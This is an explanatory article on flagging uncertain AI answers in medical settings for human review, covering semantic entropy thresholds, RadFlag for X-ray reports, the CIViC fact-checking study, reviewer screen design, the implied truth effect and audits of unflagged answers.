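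GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7 percent on all 706 questions to 76.3 percent on the 334 that passed the 0.3 threshold. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 54.8 to 68.3 percent on 499 questions. (The paper's abstract gives 63.8 percent, but the results for the two image sets add up to 68.3, which also matches the reported gain of 13.5 points.)

These results also show roughly what a reviewer would have faced if the system had sent the withheld answers to a person.

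| At the 0.3 threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 372 | 207 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 70% | 78% |
| Share of all errors flagged | 77% | 50% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 79 | 158 |

GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate overall, but twice as many of its errors went unflagged at the same threshold. If a hospital had upgraded its model without changing the threshold, the error rate among its unflagged answers would have risen from 24 to 32 percent.

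Wienholt and colleagues suggest that the 0.6 threshold may suit screening that involves a person. This makes sense if the person reads every answer anyway. If people read only the flagged answers, they would see about half of GPT-4o's errors at this lenient threshold, compared with 77 percent at the strict one.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from removing questions about abnormalities. VQA-Med has 125 questions each on the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. Both models answered more than two thirds of each of the first three types correctly, but only about 13 percent of the abnormality questions. Sending all the abnormality questions to a radiologist would have left 375 questions, on which GPT-4.1 was right 80 percent of the time. Semantic entropy left 373 questions, on which it was right 76 percent of the time, so selecting by question type would have worked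 better for this model and needed no extra samples. Semantic entropy did help GPT-4o, which reached 79 percent on the 305 questions left, compared with 74 percent on the 375 questions that weren't about abnormalities.

Low entropy did not reliably indicate a correct answer in the hardest group, the abnormality questions. GPT-4.1 had 31 of these questions below the strict threshold and got 28 of them wrong.

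#### Flags on sentences in X-ray reports

Radiologists usually need a full report rather than a short answer. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) tested flags on chest X-ray reports written by AI models. Like SelfCheckGPT, the software compares each sentence with further samples, which here are whole reports generated at a higher temperature. It flags a sentence if too few of those reports support it, according to GPT-4.

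The researchers set the threshold using 300 reports, with expert-written reports as the reference. They aimed to limit false alarms to 5 percent with conformal risk control, a method that adds a small safety margin for the size of the calibration set. Its guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those in the calibration set. The resulting threshold was six supporting reports for the model MedVersa and four for RaDialog. To produce varied but readable reports, MedVersa needed a sampling temperature of 0.5 and RaDialog needed 5.0.

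On 208 other reports, 73 percent of the flagged MedVersa sentences were false, but the flags caught only 28 percent of all the false sentences. This trade-off follows from the strict limit on false alarms. A reviewer who checked only the flagged sentences would usually find an error, but would miss most of the errors in the reports. Flags on sentences about medical devices and bones were mostly right, while flags on sentences about the lungs marked similar numbers of true and false sentences.

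Zhang and colleagues also flagged whole reports that contained several flagged sentences. The 57 flagged reports averaged 4.2 false sentences each, and the other 151 averaged 1.9. A radiologist who read only the flagged 27 percent of reports would therefore see about 45 percent of the false sentences. Part of the difference may come from length, since a longer report has more sentences that can be false or flagged. GPT-4 also marked which sentences were false, and it agreed with clinicians on 84 percent of 547 sentences.

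### A test in which people checked the flags

No one acted on the flags in either radiology study. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) came closer to a working queue in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, although their reviewers checked entries written by people rather than answers from a model. The entries belong to CIViC, a public database on what genetic variants mean for cancer treatment. Volunteers contribute to it, and a small team of editors can't keep up with checking their contributions.

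For each entry, software found relevant passages in the source article, and a language model judged three times whether they supported the entry. If any verdict differed from the one the entry implied, the software flagged the entry. This method checks both consistency and agreement with a source, so it can flag an entry even when all three verdicts agree, which a flag based on semantic entropy would never do.

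Reviewers then examined 90 entries chosen at random, both flagged and unflagged.

| | Entries | Entries with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 (28.6%) |
| Unflagged | 76 | 3 (3.9%) |

An editor who read only the flagged entries would read 16 percent of all entries and find four of the seven errors, or 57 percent. With only seven errors, the true share of errors that the flags catch could plausibly be from about 25 to 84 percent.

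An expert also reviewed all 278 flagged entries among 1,431 in the database. Of the 245 that the expert could check against the available text, 91 needed action, though editors had already rejected 25 of these. The most common fault among the other 66 was a term that was too general or too specific, such as "breast cancer" for a particular kind of breast cancer. Another 17 entries needed to use a feature that the database had added in 2023. Only 16 contained ordinary human errors, such as naming the wrong disease. Every entry in this second review was flagged, which may have led the expert to look harder for faults.

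These results are useful because they come from a real backlog in which most entries were correct. They don't show how well people would do with flags on a model's own answers. Artsi and colleagues recommend sending low-confidence outputs to clinicians but note that large independent evaluations of AI-written clinical text are still scarce.

### What should a reviewer see?

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) warns that people don't always interpret numerical confidence reliably. A semantic entropy of 0.90 is harder to interpret than a percentage. An office that has marked past cases can replace the score with a clearer statement, such as "about half of the answers with this score were wrong."

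The reviewer also needs the competing answers. For the sotorasib question, the screen could show:

- the question and the answer that the user would receive
- one full answer from each meaning cluster, such as KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D and the third protein
- the number of samples in each cluster, with refusals counted separately
- a link to a trusted source on the drug

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) is an interface of this kind for longer texts. It shows how consistent each claim is with the other samples and lets the user find passages in them that support or contradict it.

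Research on users gives some support for showing disagreement. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests detecting such inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them. However, these inconsistencies were within a single explanation, while a reviewer would be comparing separate answers.

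*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested showing users several answers at once and found no statistically significant effect on how they rated the system. In interviews, participants said they could check the answers against one another, but some saw disagreement as evidence of broad knowledge. That may be reasonable for a question about taste, but if the answers differ on whether sotorasib targets G12C or G12D, at most one can be right. The screen should therefore show the reviewer when answers conflict in this way.

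Another option is to highlight uncertain words, but *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that users have to know whether the highlighting reflects uncertainty about tokens or about meaning.

The cluster sizes could also mislead reviewers. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommends running a prompt three to five times and checking the majority answer against guidelines. In its example, four of five runs rate a patient's risk of returning to hospital as high, which the tutorial says increases confidence in that rating. But a model that rates the risk as high in only 60 percent of runs would still do so in at least four of five runs about a third of the time. The tutorial also warns that a consensus can reflect the model's bias. As a precaution, the queue could hide the counts until the reviewer has looked up the answer.

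### When a missing flag looks like approval

Flags can also affect how people treat unflagged answers. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people may think someone has checked anything without a warning.

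The same could happen with AI answers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring parts of an answer, warns that users who see some text highlighted may assume that someone has verified the rest. The danger is greatest for repeated errors. Wienholt and colleagues leave open whether withholding some answers would make radiologists rely too much on the others.

Suppose that in the invented queue, users check answers themselves when there are no flags, and find a quarter of the errors. The table shows how many errors remain if users stop checking once the office introduces flags.

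| Errors that get through | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| No flags, users check | 150 | 83 |
| Flags, users still check unflagged answers | 78 | 65 |
| Flags, users stop checking | 104 | 86 |

With the first model, the flags help even if users stop checking. With the better model, they do slightly more harm than good in that case, because reviewers find 22 percent of the errors and users would have found 25 percent on their own. This case is extreme, since most people would probably check less rather than stop. Checking unflagged answers a little less is reasonable, because they are less likely than average to be wrong.

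*SpanUQ* recommends telling users that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness and avoiding any design that suggests it does. A green tick on unflagged answers would therefore be a poor choice, but a label saying "No one has checked this answer" would be accurate.

### Auditing unflagged answers

Reviewing flagged answers shows how many of the flags were justified but not how many errors the flag missed. To find that out, an office has to review a random sample of the unflagged answers as well. If reviewers find C errors among the flagged answers, there are U unflagged answers, and a share e of the audited ones are wrong, then

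share of errors caught = C / (C + U × e)

For the first model in the invented queue, C is 96, U is 824 and e is 12.6 percent, so the share is 48 percent. A small audit gives only a rough idea of e. If 12.6 percent of the audited answers are wrong, the plausible ranges are:

| Unflagged answers audited | Error rate among unflagged answers | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6–19% | 38–66% |
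| 400 | 9–16% | 42–56% |

An office could reach 400 by auditing 20 answers a day for 20 working days. If it audits only 50 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent, which would mean about 49 errors among 824 answers. The CIViC estimate is similarly uncertain. Three errors in 76 unflagged entries suggest about 46 among all 1,153, but the total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 127.

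Audits can reveal that a flag misses many problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge, a different kind of flag, that looked for faults in AI agents handling transactions in long conversations. The judge caught about 18 percent of the recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed, though the paper treats this figure only as an order of magnitude. The reviewers also made mistakes. In one review they raised 147 suspected issues, of which a second round of checking confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22.

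The office should break down the audit results by type of question. In the radiology study, 32 percent of all GPT-4.1's unflagged answers were wrong, but for abnormality questions the figure was 90 percent. Recording the score of each missed error also helps. If most of the scores are just below the threshold, lowering it will catch more errors, but if most are 0, the office needs a second model or an outside source.

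Auditors should check each answer against a source, since a repeated error can look plausible. They should also not know which answers were flagged. Mixing the audit cases into the ordinary queue is an easy way to arrange this, provided the screen shows the same information for every case.

The audited answers can help set the next threshold. Flagged cases alone wouldn't be enough, because they include none from below the current threshold. Before an office switches to a new model, it can run it alongside the old one without showing users its answers. Artsi and colleagues describe hospitals adopting such "shadow deployments", partly because model updates appear every few weeks. Reviewers could grade a sample of the new model's answers during this period, so that the office has a suitable threshold on the day it switches.
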